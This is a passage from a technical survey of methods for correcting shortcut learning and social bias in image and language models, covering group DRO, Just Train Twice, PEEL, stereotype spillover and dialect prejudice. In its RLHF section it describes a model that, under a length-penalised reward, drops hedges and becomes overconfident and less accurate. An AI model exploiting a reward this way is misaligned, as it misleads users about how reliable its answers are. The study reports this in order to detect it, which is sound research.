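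Partial information can be enough. Lin and colleagues' own method, also called ZIN, splits the data into environments using extra facts about each example, such as when or where someone took a photograph. These facts must add nothing about the right answer once the core features are known, and for every shortcut, some split based on them must change how well that shortcut predicts the answer. In a test on detecting smiles in celebrity photographs, where gender was the shortcut, ordinary training had an accuracy of 47.6% in the worst test environment. Without the gender labels, ZIN did no better with one extra attribute but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, including age, glasses and blond hair. IRM, which had the gender labels, reached 75.0%. The researchers did not have to identify gender as the shortcut for ZIN, but they did have to choose attributes that met both conditions.

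The theorem rules out a general procedure for finding the shortcut in data where the shortcut is still linked to the answer. This is consistent with the earlier finding that fine-tuning can remove a bias by accident, because in that case new data broke the link.

### What the standard corrections need to know

Most correction methods get the missing information from group labels, but they differ in how many labels they need and how they use them. Researchers usually compare these methods on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The model has to tell water birds from land birds, and the background is the shortcut. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In CelebA, the model has to sort celebrity faces into blond and not blond, and gender is the shortcut. Blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training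 images.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, needs the most labels. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a network can do well while failing on 56 of them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimised the loss of the worst group instead:

minimise over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; x, y)

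Here θ denotes the model's parameters, n_g is the number of training examples in group g, ℓ is the loss on one example, and the sum runs over the examples in that group. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. For each example it draws, it raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows with the loss, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. It then updates the model by a step proportional to the group's weight, so groups with high losses come to dominate the training.

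Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so somebody has to define the groups first. Sagawa and colleagues already knew the shortcut, so they defined a group for each combination of background and bird type. The labels alone were not enough, because a large network can fit every training example perfectly, which brings the worst group's training loss close to zero and leaves group DRO nothing to correct. Under standard settings, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with or without group DRO. Group DRO helped only when the researchers stopped the network from fitting the training data perfectly, for example with a much heavier penalty on large weights. Under that penalty, worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with group DRO and 37.8% with ordinary training.

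Deep feature reweighting needs far fewer labels. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small dataset containing equal numbers of examples from each group. The new layer is a logistic regression on the network's internal features, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero. They trained this layer on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

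The method works because a biased network often learns the core feature without using it much. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every water bird appeared on water and every land bird on land. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%. It could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the scenery.

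Lin and colleagues' problem also arises inside a network. The bird and the background predicted the answer equally well in those training images, and nothing in the images indicated which one the task was about. Kirichenko and colleagues supplied that information through the balanced set, which nobody can build without knowing that the background matters. But they could not recover the core feature well from the network's internal features when that feature was complex (telling cars from trucks) and a very simple shortcut predicted the answer perfectly. A new last layer also cannot undo any mixing in the frozen layers, as with Salman and colleagues' yellow squares.

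Just Train Twice, or JTT, uses no group labels in training. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained a first model for a limited number of steps and collected the training examples it got wrong, the error set E. They then trained a second model with extra weight on those examples:

J = λ Σ ℓ(x, y) over examples in E + Σ ℓ(x, y) over all other examples

With λ = 50, for instance, each example the first model gets wrong counts fifty times. The idea is that a briefly trained model fits examples that follow the shortcut and fails on the counterexamples, so its mistakes can be used in place of group labels. The first model's training must stop early, because a model trained for too long may fit every example and leave E empty.

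The best stopping point and the best value of λ depend on the dataset. Liu and colleagues chose both by measuring worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a smaller set of examples held back from training. This requires a group label for each validation example, and they found those labels essential. Kirichenko and colleagues observed that virtually all methods in this literature use group-labelled data to choose their settings, even those that train without it.

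Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison gives these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Validation set, to train the last layer and choose settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |

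All four rows use a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, but small differences between them may still come from the details of training, which matter a good deal. Sagawa and colleagues reported 63.7% for ordinary training on Waterbirds with the same design, 11 points below the figure here. Correcting the bias with deep feature reweighting also lowered average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

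Methods that use more group labels do not always rank higher. Deep feature reweighting performs about as well as group DRO with group labels on the validation set alone. But having a few group labels is much better than having none, provided they label the right attribute. An employer who labelled a validation set by age would tune JTT to protect older applicants and might never learn how it treated women.

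### Corrections without a named bias

Several papers from 2026 try to remove the remaining dependence on labels by replacing them with assumptions about how shortcuts behave. Their results are the best evidence against the survey's awareness condition.

The most common assumption is that networks learn shortcuts first. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, used it to look for a less biased network inside a biased one. They left the original weights unchanged and gave each neuron or filter an on/off switch, which they trained to minimise

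J = L_r + γ I(b̂, b)

L_r is the classification loss with extra weight on counterexamples. The label b records each example's shortcut value, b̂ is a small extra classifier's prediction of b from the network's internal features, and I measures how much information b̂ carries about b. Minimising J therefore favours switching off parts of the network that carry information about the shortcut. Both terms depend on b, and the paper's main results use true labels for b.

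In a further experiment on CelebA, the researchers inferred b by training a second network for a single pass through the data and using its predictions as the shortcut labels. They assumed that so little training would teach it mainly the shortcut. Accuracy on an unbiased test set rose from 76.5% to 87.5%, compared with about 90% with true labels. This is a strong result, but the average covers only the three best runs. De Moura Matos and colleagues also use an unbiased validation set, when they have one, to select the final set of switches, and building such a set requires knowing the bias. The switches from the last training step, which need no validation set, gave 85.1%. These figures are for a smaller network, ResNet-18, and do not measure worst-group accuracy, so they are not comparable with those in the table above.

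The assumption fails when the core feature is the easier one to learn. This happened to EIIL on the coloured digits, where the first model correctly relied on colour. A screening model might likewise learn within one pass that applicants without a required licence never get the job. If an engineer then treated that feature as the shortcut, the correction would teach the model to ignore a legitimate requirement.

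A related approach starts from the mistakes of a finished model. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, broke a network's internal activity into about ten recurring visual "concepts" for each class, such as foliage or open water. For each misclassified image, they calculated how the activity would have to change to bring the network closer to the right answer. They then scored each concept by

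S = ½ (E_FN + E_FP)

E_FN measures how consistently the change switches the concept on in images that belong to the class but that the network missed. E_FP measures how consistently it switches the concept off in images that the network wrongly assigned to the class. The reasoning is that a missed water bird still has the body of a water bird, so the network probably missed it because the image lacked water. The researchers counted concepts that scored above 0.55 as biased and suppressed them when the model was in use, without changing any weights.

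Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Suppressing the same number of concepts at random gave 43.7% and 45.4%, respectively. The Waterbirds network was a ResNet-18, so its 63.8% can't be fairly compared with the ResNet-50 results. On CelebA the network design was the same, and the method fell well short of JTT's 81.1%, though it needed no retraining and no group labels for the images it analysed.

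The CelebA result weakens the case for naming a bias. Suppressing concepts such as hair shape, eye make-up and dark backgrounds helped the group for which gender was the problem, even though none of the suppressed concepts corresponded closely to gender. On Waterbirds the method was perhaps more useful, because a person could name the shortcut by looking at the image patches behind the suppressed concepts, which showed vegetation for land birds and sea for water birds.

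The approach depends on having enough mistakes to analyse, on those mistakes coming from the shortcut, and on the network keeping the shortcut separate from the core feature. On coloured digits, Vitry and colleagues found that suppression reduced worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to as little as 15.0%, probably because colour and shape were entangled. When they applied suppression to a network with no colour bias, worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%, depending on the images they used to look for bias. An engineer who applies the method without knowing whether a model is biased therefore risks damaging a fair one. The method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, but the researchers validated the 0.55 threshold on datasets whose shortcuts they knew.

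Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, used similarity instead of mistakes to find shortcuts. They assumed that two images from different classes probably share a shortcut if a pre-trained model represents them very similarly. They tested this on UrbanCars, a set of pictures of city and country cars with two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. At least one shortcut was shared by 18.1% of all pairs of training images from different classes, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs.

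The correction is a single matrix W that transforms the features coming out of the frozen model. Training adjusts W to reduce

mean of max(0, s − m_push) over similar pairs from different classes + mean of max(0, m_pull − s) over dissimilar pairs from the same class

where s is the similarity of a pair after the transformation. The first term pushes lookalikes from different classes apart until their similarity falls to m_push, and the second pulls members of a class together until theirs reaches m_pull. A simple classifier then learns the task from the transformed features. In the survey's taxonomy, this would be closer to a fair module than to fine-tuning.

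Accuracy on UrbanCars for the worst group with both shortcuts broken rose from 38.7% to 81.2% with a version of CLIP, a much larger model than the ResNets above. CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 73.7% to 80.0%. The gain depends heavily on the starting model. With DINOv3, an image model trained without captions, the UrbanCars figure rose only from 80.7% to 83.9% in a single run.

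The same paper shows that correctly naming a bias can do little to help correct it. Mertia and colleagues also tested PRISM, a method that uses a language model to predict likely shortcuts from the class names and then removes the corresponding directions from CLIP's features. On UrbanCars it reached 3.2%, compared with 38.7% for a classifier with no correction. When the researchers replaced the language model's predictions with expert descriptions of the two true shortcuts, PRISM improved to 17.7%, still less than half the uncorrected figure. The directions for background and object overlapped, and removing them probably also removed information about the cars. PRISM did better on datasets with one familiar shortcut. On a set of photographs of people in action, for example, it raised worst-group accuracy from 70.4% to 81.7%.

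Examples can look alike without sharing a shortcut, however. Two applicants with nearly identical qualifications may have received opposite hiring decisions because the case was close. Pushing them apart would make the model exaggerate any small difference between them. The 94.8% figure comes from a dataset built to contain two strong shortcuts, and confirming it required labels for both. Mertia and colleagues also tuned the similarity thresholds separately for each dataset on a validation split. If they judged those settings by worst-group accuracy, they needed group labels then too.

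*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) automates the naming of biases. A model that handles both images and text lists the attributes it finds in each training picture. For each class, the software keeps the attributes that make the class more likely and selects the one with the highest mutual information, which is the one that most reduces uncertainty about whether a picture belongs to the class. On a set of faces sorted into young and old, it selected "woman" as the bias of the young class. An image editor then produces counterexamples, such as young men and old women, and the researchers train a classifier on the original and edited pictures.

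Seo and colleagues exclude the name of the class, since "young" would otherwise be selected. But the core feature can appear under other names. If the listed attributes include "wrinkles" and wrinkles predict old age better than gender does, the software will select wrinkles and the editor will remove the evidence needed for the task. In the employer's records, the same rule would select confident wording because it matches the outcome more often than the test does, which would be correct for the programming job but wrong for the sales job.

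### Names, labels and assumptions

The survey's phrase "be aware of fairness problems" covers three kinds of knowledge that these experiments distinguish. An engineer may know the name of the attribute behind a bias, have labels for it, or make an assumption that identifies it.

The name matters least of the three for the correction itself. Vitry and colleagues improved results for blond men without isolating gender, and Mertia and colleagues dealt with two shortcuts without giving their method a description of either. PRISM did worse than no correction even with both shortcuts correctly described. If the survey means that someone must be able to say what the bias is before training can reduce it, these results and the accidental corrections in the previous section are evidence against that claim. A name is still useful for deciding which labels to collect.

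Group labels make a large difference to how well a bias can be corrected. With the same network design on CelebA, the methods that used group labels reached between 81% and 89% worst-group accuracy, and the one that used none reached 54%. Much of the benefit comes from a small labelled set, which costs less than labelling everything. Without labels, nobody would know that the label-free methods work, because every worst-group accuracy given here comes from a test set in which somebody had recorded the background, the object or the person's gender.

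An assumption about the bias can replace labels during training, and Lin and colleagues' theorem explains why some replacement is needed when labels are missing. The assumption might be, for instance, that the bias is easier to learn than the real task. Making it requires only a limited awareness of the bias, and an engineer can do so without suspecting any group in particular. But the training data cannot confirm the assumption, and the benchmarks are a poor guide to how often it holds, because researchers choose them for their strong and obvious shortcuts.

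So the awareness condition is too strong as the survey words it. Deliberate correction requires information from outside the original data, but not necessarily the name of the bias. The name, or at least a suspicion, still seems indispensable in one important case, when the recorded answers are themselves biased, because all of these methods take those answers as correct. That is safe in Waterbirds, since nobody disputes which birds are water birds. In hiring records, however, past recruiters may have rejected women because they were women. A model that learns to do the same makes no mistakes by the standard of those records, so JTT has no errors to upweight and a gradient probe has none to examine. Lin and colleagues define core features as the direct causes of the recorded answer. By that definition, gender would be a core feature of the recruiters' decisions, and a method that worked perfectly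 would preserve it. To correct this kind of bias, someone must first doubt the recorded answers, and that person needs some idea of whom the recruiters treated unfairly.

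## What happens to the biases that a correction leaves out

An engineer who knows about one bias and has the means to correct it satisfies the narrower form of the survey's awareness condition. The model probably has other biases, and fine-tuning against the known one may reduce or worsen them, an effect called spillover. If correcting known biases also tended to reduce unknown ones, practitioners would have much less need to diagnose those first.

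### Two shortcuts in one picture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, the picture set mentioned earlier, to study models that have learned two shortcuts at once, the background and the object beside the car. In the training pictures, city cars such as sedans usually appear in places like alleys, next to something like a fire hydrant, and country cars such as trucks usually appear on forest or field roads, next to something like a cow. The background fits the car in 95% of these pictures, and so does the object, independently of the background. Both therefore fit in 90.25% of the pictures, and neither fits in 0.25%. According to the supplement to the published version, *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), the training set has 8,000 pictures, so only about 20 have both an unusual background and an unusual object. In the test set, every combination is equally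 common.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 normally and then with several correction methods. For one of these, group DRO, they provided group labels for the background, the object, or both. The accuracies below are calculated from the gaps they report.

| Training | Only the background is unusual | Only the object is unusual | Both are unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
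| Group DRO, background labels | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Labelling the background made the model better at handling unusual backgrounds but much worse at handling unusual objects, and labelling the object did the reverse. Li and colleagues named this the Whac-A-Mole problem, after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

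They tested four methods that use labels, giving each method labels for only one of the two shortcuts at a time. In all eight experiments, accuracy fell on pictures where only the unlabelled shortcut was unusual. The fall ranged from about 3 points with deep feature reweighting to 49 points with a method that discards training pictures until the groups are the same size. But in all eight, accuracy rose on pictures where both shortcuts were unusual, which ordinary training handled worst. An engineer who looked only at worst-group accuracy would usually have concluded that the correction had worked.

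Methods that infer the shortcut from a model's mistakes had the same problem. After one pass through the data, an ordinary model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of test pictures and the object in only 60.6%, so its mistakes were mainly on pictures with unusual backgrounds. Giving those mistakes extra weight, as Just Train Twice does, lowered accuracy on unusual objects from 86.4% to 82.6%. After two passes, the model followed the two shortcuts about equally, and this time the correction lowered accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 82.3% to 71.3%. These methods assume that networks learn shortcuts first, which is of limited help when a network learns different shortcuts at different times.

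The last row of the table is Li and colleagues' own method. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, such as pictures with swapped backgrounds, and another small classifier sets how much weight each layer gets. The method needs no labels for individual pictures, but someone has to name both shortcuts to write the alterations.

The researchers also found a naturally occurring shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and networks had learned to associate the watermark with cartons. Adding a watermark to every test picture cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The researchers then retrained the last layer on pictures with altered textures, to make the network rely less on texture. Before this retraining, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points, and afterwards it raised it by 36. But ImageNet's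 standard test set has only 50 cartons, so the difference is three pictures. The evidence for the Whac-A-Mole problem is much stronger in UrbanCars than in natural photographs.

### A rule for two or more shortcuts

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains why one group can get worse while the worst group improves. The explanation uses a linear classifier with one core feature and several shortcuts, all independent of one another once the right answer is known. Each feature has a salience, defined in the main version of the theory as

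s = log(u / (1 − u))

where u is how often the feature points to the right answer in the training data. A shortcut that is right 88% of the time has a salience of about 2. A correction "covers" a shortcut if it edits the training examples so that the shortcut varies at random. The model's margin for a group is then

core salience + saliences of the uncovered shortcuts that help − saliences of the uncovered shortcuts that mislead

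If the margin is positive and the core feature points to the right answer, the model classifies the group's examples correctly. The same rule holds for noiseless data, except that salience is the square of a feature's size.

Suppose a screening model has learned from records in which skill has a salience of 1, being a man 1.5, and writing in the standard dialect 2. The table gives the margins for skilled applicants who deserve to advance.

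| Applicant | No correction | Gender covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, standard dialect | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Woman, standard dialect | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Man, other dialect | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Woman, other dialect | −2.5 | −1 | 1 |

Before any correction, the model advances a skilled man who writes in another dialect. His skill adds 1 to his margin, being a man adds 1.5, and his dialect subtracts 2, which leaves 0.5. Once fine-tuning has removed the bias toward men, his margin is 1 − 2 = −1 and the model rejects him, although its weight on dialect has not changed. Alavi therefore attributes the Whac-A-Mole effect to the loss of a bias that happened to offset another, whereas Li and colleagues describe a model that relies more heavily on the remaining shortcut.

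Covering a shortcut of salience s makes the model wrong about a group it used to get right when two conditions hold: the shortcut was helping that group, and the group's margin was above 0 but no greater than s. Both hold here, because gender was helping the group, and the group's margin of 0.5 was less than gender's salience of 1.5.

The worst group is always one in which every uncovered shortcut misleads. Its margin is the core salience minus the saliences of all the uncovered shortcuts, so covering another shortcut can only raise that margin. In the example, it rises from −2.5 to −1. Worst-group accuracy can't fall as coverage grows, but it may not rise either, since the model still rejects everyone with a margin of −1.

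This guarantee offers limited protection. In the example, worst-group accuracy is zero before and after the correction, but the corrected model rejects two groups instead of one. If the shortcuts fail as often in use as in the training data, the share of these deserving applicants that the model rejects rises from about 2% to about 12%, because men who write in another dialect are more common than women who do.

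An engineer doesn't have to cover every shortcut if the core feature outweighs the uncovered ones combined. If skill had a salience of 1.8, covering dialect alone would leave every skilled applicant with a positive margin, even though the model still preferred men. An unknown bias can therefore remain in the model without harming yes-or-no decisions, but an employer who ranked applicants by score would still place skilled women below equally skilled men.

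### Testing the rule on deep networks

Alavi tested these predictions on pictures of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each one matched the right answer 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 trained on the pictures was 99.2% accurate on similar test pictures and 0% accurate in its worst group. Alavi then trained networks with each of the 16 possible sets of shortcuts covered and measured their accuracy on all 16 groups. Worst-group accuracy reached 70.9% with all four covered, close to the roughly 73% that the core feature alone could support.

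The theory also predicted most of the changes in individual groups. Covering one more shortcut produced a statistically significant change in 72.5% of the 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. When the newly covered shortcut had been helping a group and another shortcut still misled the model, accuracy dropped by 32.7 points on average.

Further corrections were predicted to have no effect on groups misled only by shortcuts that were already covered, but these groups lost 8.5 points on average. Their core feature was sometimes too weak to identify the animal, and the model had been relying on the remaining shortcuts to get the right answer.

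A second experiment is closer to ordinary fine-tuning because it started from a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. It used a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. These drops were small, perhaps because the pre-trained network could already recognise birds well. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered and to 98.2% with both covered.

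Alavi also tested whether correcting several shortcuts protects a model against others of the same general kind. The cat and dog pictures now had eight shortcuts, and the correction covered four. Accuracy on groups misled only by the other four fell by 42.4 points on average. It fell significantly in 11 of these 15 groups and improved in none. This is evidence against the idea that correcting several shortcuts teaches a network to avoid shortcuts in general.

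These results led to a procedure called PEEL, for "propose, edit, evaluate, learn". It starts with a pool of possible edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark. The software applies each edit and compares the change in the model's score with the changes caused by edits known to be irrelevant. People or other models then check a sample of the edited pictures to catch edits that changed the animal or object itself. PEEL retrains the model on the edits that pass and repeats the process until no remaining edit changes the score by an unusual amount. It uses scores instead of final answers because several shortcuts may support the same answer. With eight shortcuts, changing one at a time rarely changed the answer, and a test based on answers found nothing in three of five runs.

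On UrbanCars, PEEL reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1%, against 86.9% for deep feature reweighting with group labels and 20.0% for ordinary training. But it had a list of edits designed for that dataset's two shortcuts. A version that looked for shortcuts in the model's own mistakes did equally well when it could choose from the same edits. When an image generator had to make the edits, worst-group accuracy fell to 72.0%, and on CelebA this version did no better than no correction. The inspection step also matters. In the Waterbirds experiment with only the background covered, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the training pictures had the wrong kind of bird pasted in.

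PEEL therefore weakens the case for requiring a person to name every bias in advance, but someone or something still has to propose an edit that changes the relevant feature. The original training data alone cannot identify that feature, as Lin and colleagues' impossibility result in the previous section shows.

### Stereotypes that nobody targeted

In image experiments, researchers deliberately add a few independent shortcuts. Stereotypes in language models are harder to separate because text about religion often mentions nationality, and text about occupations often mentions gender. Training against one stereotype may therefore change how a model represents others.

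Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four corrections to ten language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each correction targeted gender, race, religion or profession, and they measured its effect on all four. Only one of the corrections changes a model's weights:

| Method | What it changes | Runs that lowered the targeted stereotype score |
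|---|---|---|
| Logit steering | Internal activity in one layer, during use | 35.0% |
| Activation patching | Internal activity in the last five layers, during use | 42.5% |
| Prompt debiasing | The prompt | 45.0% |
| BiasEdit | The weights of one layer | 72.5% |

(This BiasEdit is unrelated to Seo and colleagues' image-editing method of the same name. It trains small auxiliary networks to calculate changes to the weights.)

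The test was StereoSet, in which each item has an opening sentence and three possible continuations. After an opening about a Hispanic neighbour, for example, one continuation fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is about dogs. The stereotype score, SS, is the percentage of items in which the model finds the stereotyped continuation more probable than the contradicting one, so 50 is ideal. The language modelling score, LMS, is the percentage in which it finds at least one of those two more probable than the unrelated one. Chand and colleagues used a combined score for their main results:

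ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

The targeted category's combined score improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Among the measurements of untargeted categories, 31.5% showed a significant decline.

These figures show that the corrections often did damage, but much of that damage may not have been an increase in bias. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 has an ICAT of 72. If its LMS falls to 80 and its SS stays at 60, its ICAT falls to 64. Three of the four methods also failed to reduce the targeted stereotype in most runs, and the side effects of a failed correction are weak evidence about the side effects of a successful one. Religion had both the best and the worst spillovers, perhaps partly because it had only 78 test items, compared with 976 for race. The study's most relevant result for fine-tuning is that BiasEdit, the method that changed weights, worked most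 often but had by far the most variable effects.

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, found mostly favourable spillovers with a method that does fine-tune. Their method, HEIMAT, prompts a model to reveal which groups it associates with a situation, then builds sets of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. Fine-tuning reduces

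L = (1/n) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

where pᵢ is the model's set of probabilities for the next or missing word in the i-th sentence, p̄ is the average over the n sentences, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The loss is zero when changing the group makes no difference to the prediction.

The researchers fine-tuned five small models, three English and two French, on gender and race only. They then tested the models on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences on which a score of 50 again means no overall preference for stereotypes. It covers seven categories that the fine-tuning did not target, including religion, age and disability. Of the 35 scores for these categories, 26 moved closer to 50 and 9 moved further away. BERT's score for religion fell from 71.4 to 43.8, but its score for age rose from 55.2 to 63.2. In the French model CamemBERT, the score for disability rose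 from 62.1 to 77.3.

This is some of the most direct evidence against the strong reading of the awareness condition, that fine-tuning cannot correct a bias nobody knows about. Lan and colleagues reduced BERT's bias about religion without needing to know it was there. But they compared the debiased models only with the originals, so their results can't separate the effect of debiasing from the effect of further training in general. Scores far from 50 also have more room to move towards it than away from it, so almost any disturbance to a strongly biased model could produce some improvement. Several categories are also small. The English test has only 60 pairs about disability, so each pair accounts for 1.7 points.

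The two language studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because they used different methods and measures. Lan and colleagues trained models to give similar predictions for different groups, while most of Chand and colleagues' methods subtracted a direction from a model's internal activity or added instructions to its prompt. One study counted every change in a bias score, and the other counted only significant declines in a score that also includes coherence. Whether biases share internal features probably matters too. Alavi's shortcuts were independent by design, and correcting some of them did not help with the rest. If a language model uses some of the same features to represent race, nationality and religion, changing those features to correct one bias will affect the others, and it is hard to predict whether they will grow or shrink. Age bias grew when HEIMAT was used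 on BERT, and an engineer who had not tested for it would have had no reason to expect the increase.

### When the correction changes a reward

Developers often fine-tune language models with a reward instead of correct answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Reward models have biases of their own, such as giving higher scores to longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when developers correct one of these biases and continue to optimise.

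They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward that subtracted a penalty for length:

corrected reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

A token is a word or part of a word. The researchers used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
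| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty was probably the cause. Hedging makes answers longer, and reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores, so dropping the hedges was an easy way to raise the corrected reward. The experiment involved only one small language model and one reward model, and length is not a sensitive attribute, but a fairness correction that works through a reward could go wrong in the same way.

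Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and distinguish it from two other outcomes. A successful correction improves the true quality of the answers without shifting any other irrelevant feature. An overcorrection lowers quality, also without such a shift. In substitution, another irrelevant feature shifts and quality fails to improve. (They treat an improvement in quality accompanied by a shift as a contaminated success.)

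They then prove that developers can't tell these outcomes apart by testing the reward model on a fixed collection of prompts and answers, which they call the audit distribution. This remains true even if the developers know the true quality of every answer in the collection. The reason lies in how RLHF changes a language model. In the standard theory, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

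(starting model's probability of the answer) × exp(reward / β)

where β controls how close the trained model stays to the starting one. The result depends on the starting model, and the audit collection need not contain any of that model's answers.

Suppose length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution in the starting model's answers, with covariance c, and the reward rises by g for each unit of length. Training on this reward shifts average confidence by gc/β through length alone, so removing the length term changes average confidence by −gc/β. If the starting model's shorter answers tend to be more confident, c is negative and the correction raises confidence. If length and confidence are unrelated, the correction leaves average confidence unchanged. The audit collection can be the same in both cases, because c describes the starting model's answers and the collection may come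 from other sources. The proof uses a setting of this kind, in which four starting models lead to four different outcomes while every score on the audit collection stays the same.

A second theorem describes what evidence would be enough to show that a correction succeeded. Developers have to examine answers from models trained with the original and corrected rewards. They also have to measure true quality and every irrelevant feature, besides the one being corrected, that could shift. Even then, the conclusion covers only the features they measured. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to establish success. Twelve showed an improvement in the trained model's answers but did not report what happened to the other features.

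The impossibility result is about testing a reward, so it applies less directly to a screener that an employer fine-tunes on labelled applications. The employer can count the finished model's decisions on a representative set of applications, and the model's decisions don't change which applications are in that set. But the proof does show that certifying a reward as fair once doesn't remove the need to re-test the models trained on it.

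### Prejudice about a dialect

A correction can also miss part of the bias it is aimed at. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared what language models associated with African Americans when a prompt mentioned race and when it used African American English without mentioning race. For the second test, which they called matched guise probing, they inserted tweets in that dialect and in standard American English into prompts about the speaker, then compared the probabilities the models gave to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". Some tweets were matched in meaning, with "I be so happy" in one version and "I am so happy" in the other.

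The researchers compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. They rated the favourability of the adjectives each model most associated with African Americans on a scale from −2 to 2. When the prompt named African Americans, the rating rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. For speakers of African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change. Overall, the models they tested convicted the defendant in 68.7% of hypothetical trials when the defendant's statement was in African American English, compared with 62.1% when it was in standard English.

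Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers removed the kind of racism they knew to look for. Filters and human raters catch open hostility towards a named group, but no step in the usual training process targeted prejudice about dialect. If this explanation is right, it is a large-scale example of the awareness condition. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because two commercial models may differ in more than their use of human feedback.

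Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran a more controlled test by doing the training themselves. They applied three preference-training methods to Llama 3 8B and one of them to Mistral 7B, then repeated the dialect test. None of the methods changed the overall pattern of associations with the dialect much, but associations with named racial groups changed more easily. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on instructions before preference training made the model harder to change. In the matched tweets, the average change in its associations with personality traits fell from 0.175 to 0.053.

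Both studies found that training on general preferences did little to reduce dialect bias, but some of their other results differ. In the later study, Llama 3 associated African American English with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. When prompts named the racial group, the traits most associated with African Americans were unfavourable on average in every model the later study tested, whereas Hofmann and colleagues had found favourable ones in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

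Barnhart and colleagues also translated the preference data into African American English, in case the models had seen too little of it. Training on the translations shifted the associations slightly but left the overall pattern in place. Text in a dialect does not necessarily contain examples of the bias against its speakers. The models learned from the preference data which answers to users' requests were helpful and harmless, and those answers may contain few judgements about whether a speaker of the dialect is intelligent or lazy.

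In one experiment, training made the less visible bias worse. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that alignment training reduced a model's agreement with explicit statements linking race to negative ideas. But when the model had to assign the words "black" and "white" to negative items, it chose "black" 91.4% of the time, up from 64.1% before alignment. When names made the reference to race clear, aligned models showed much less of this bias (38.5%). The researchers conclude that alignment had led the models to treat the ambiguous words as colours, so they did not apply what they had learned about avoiding racial stereotypes.

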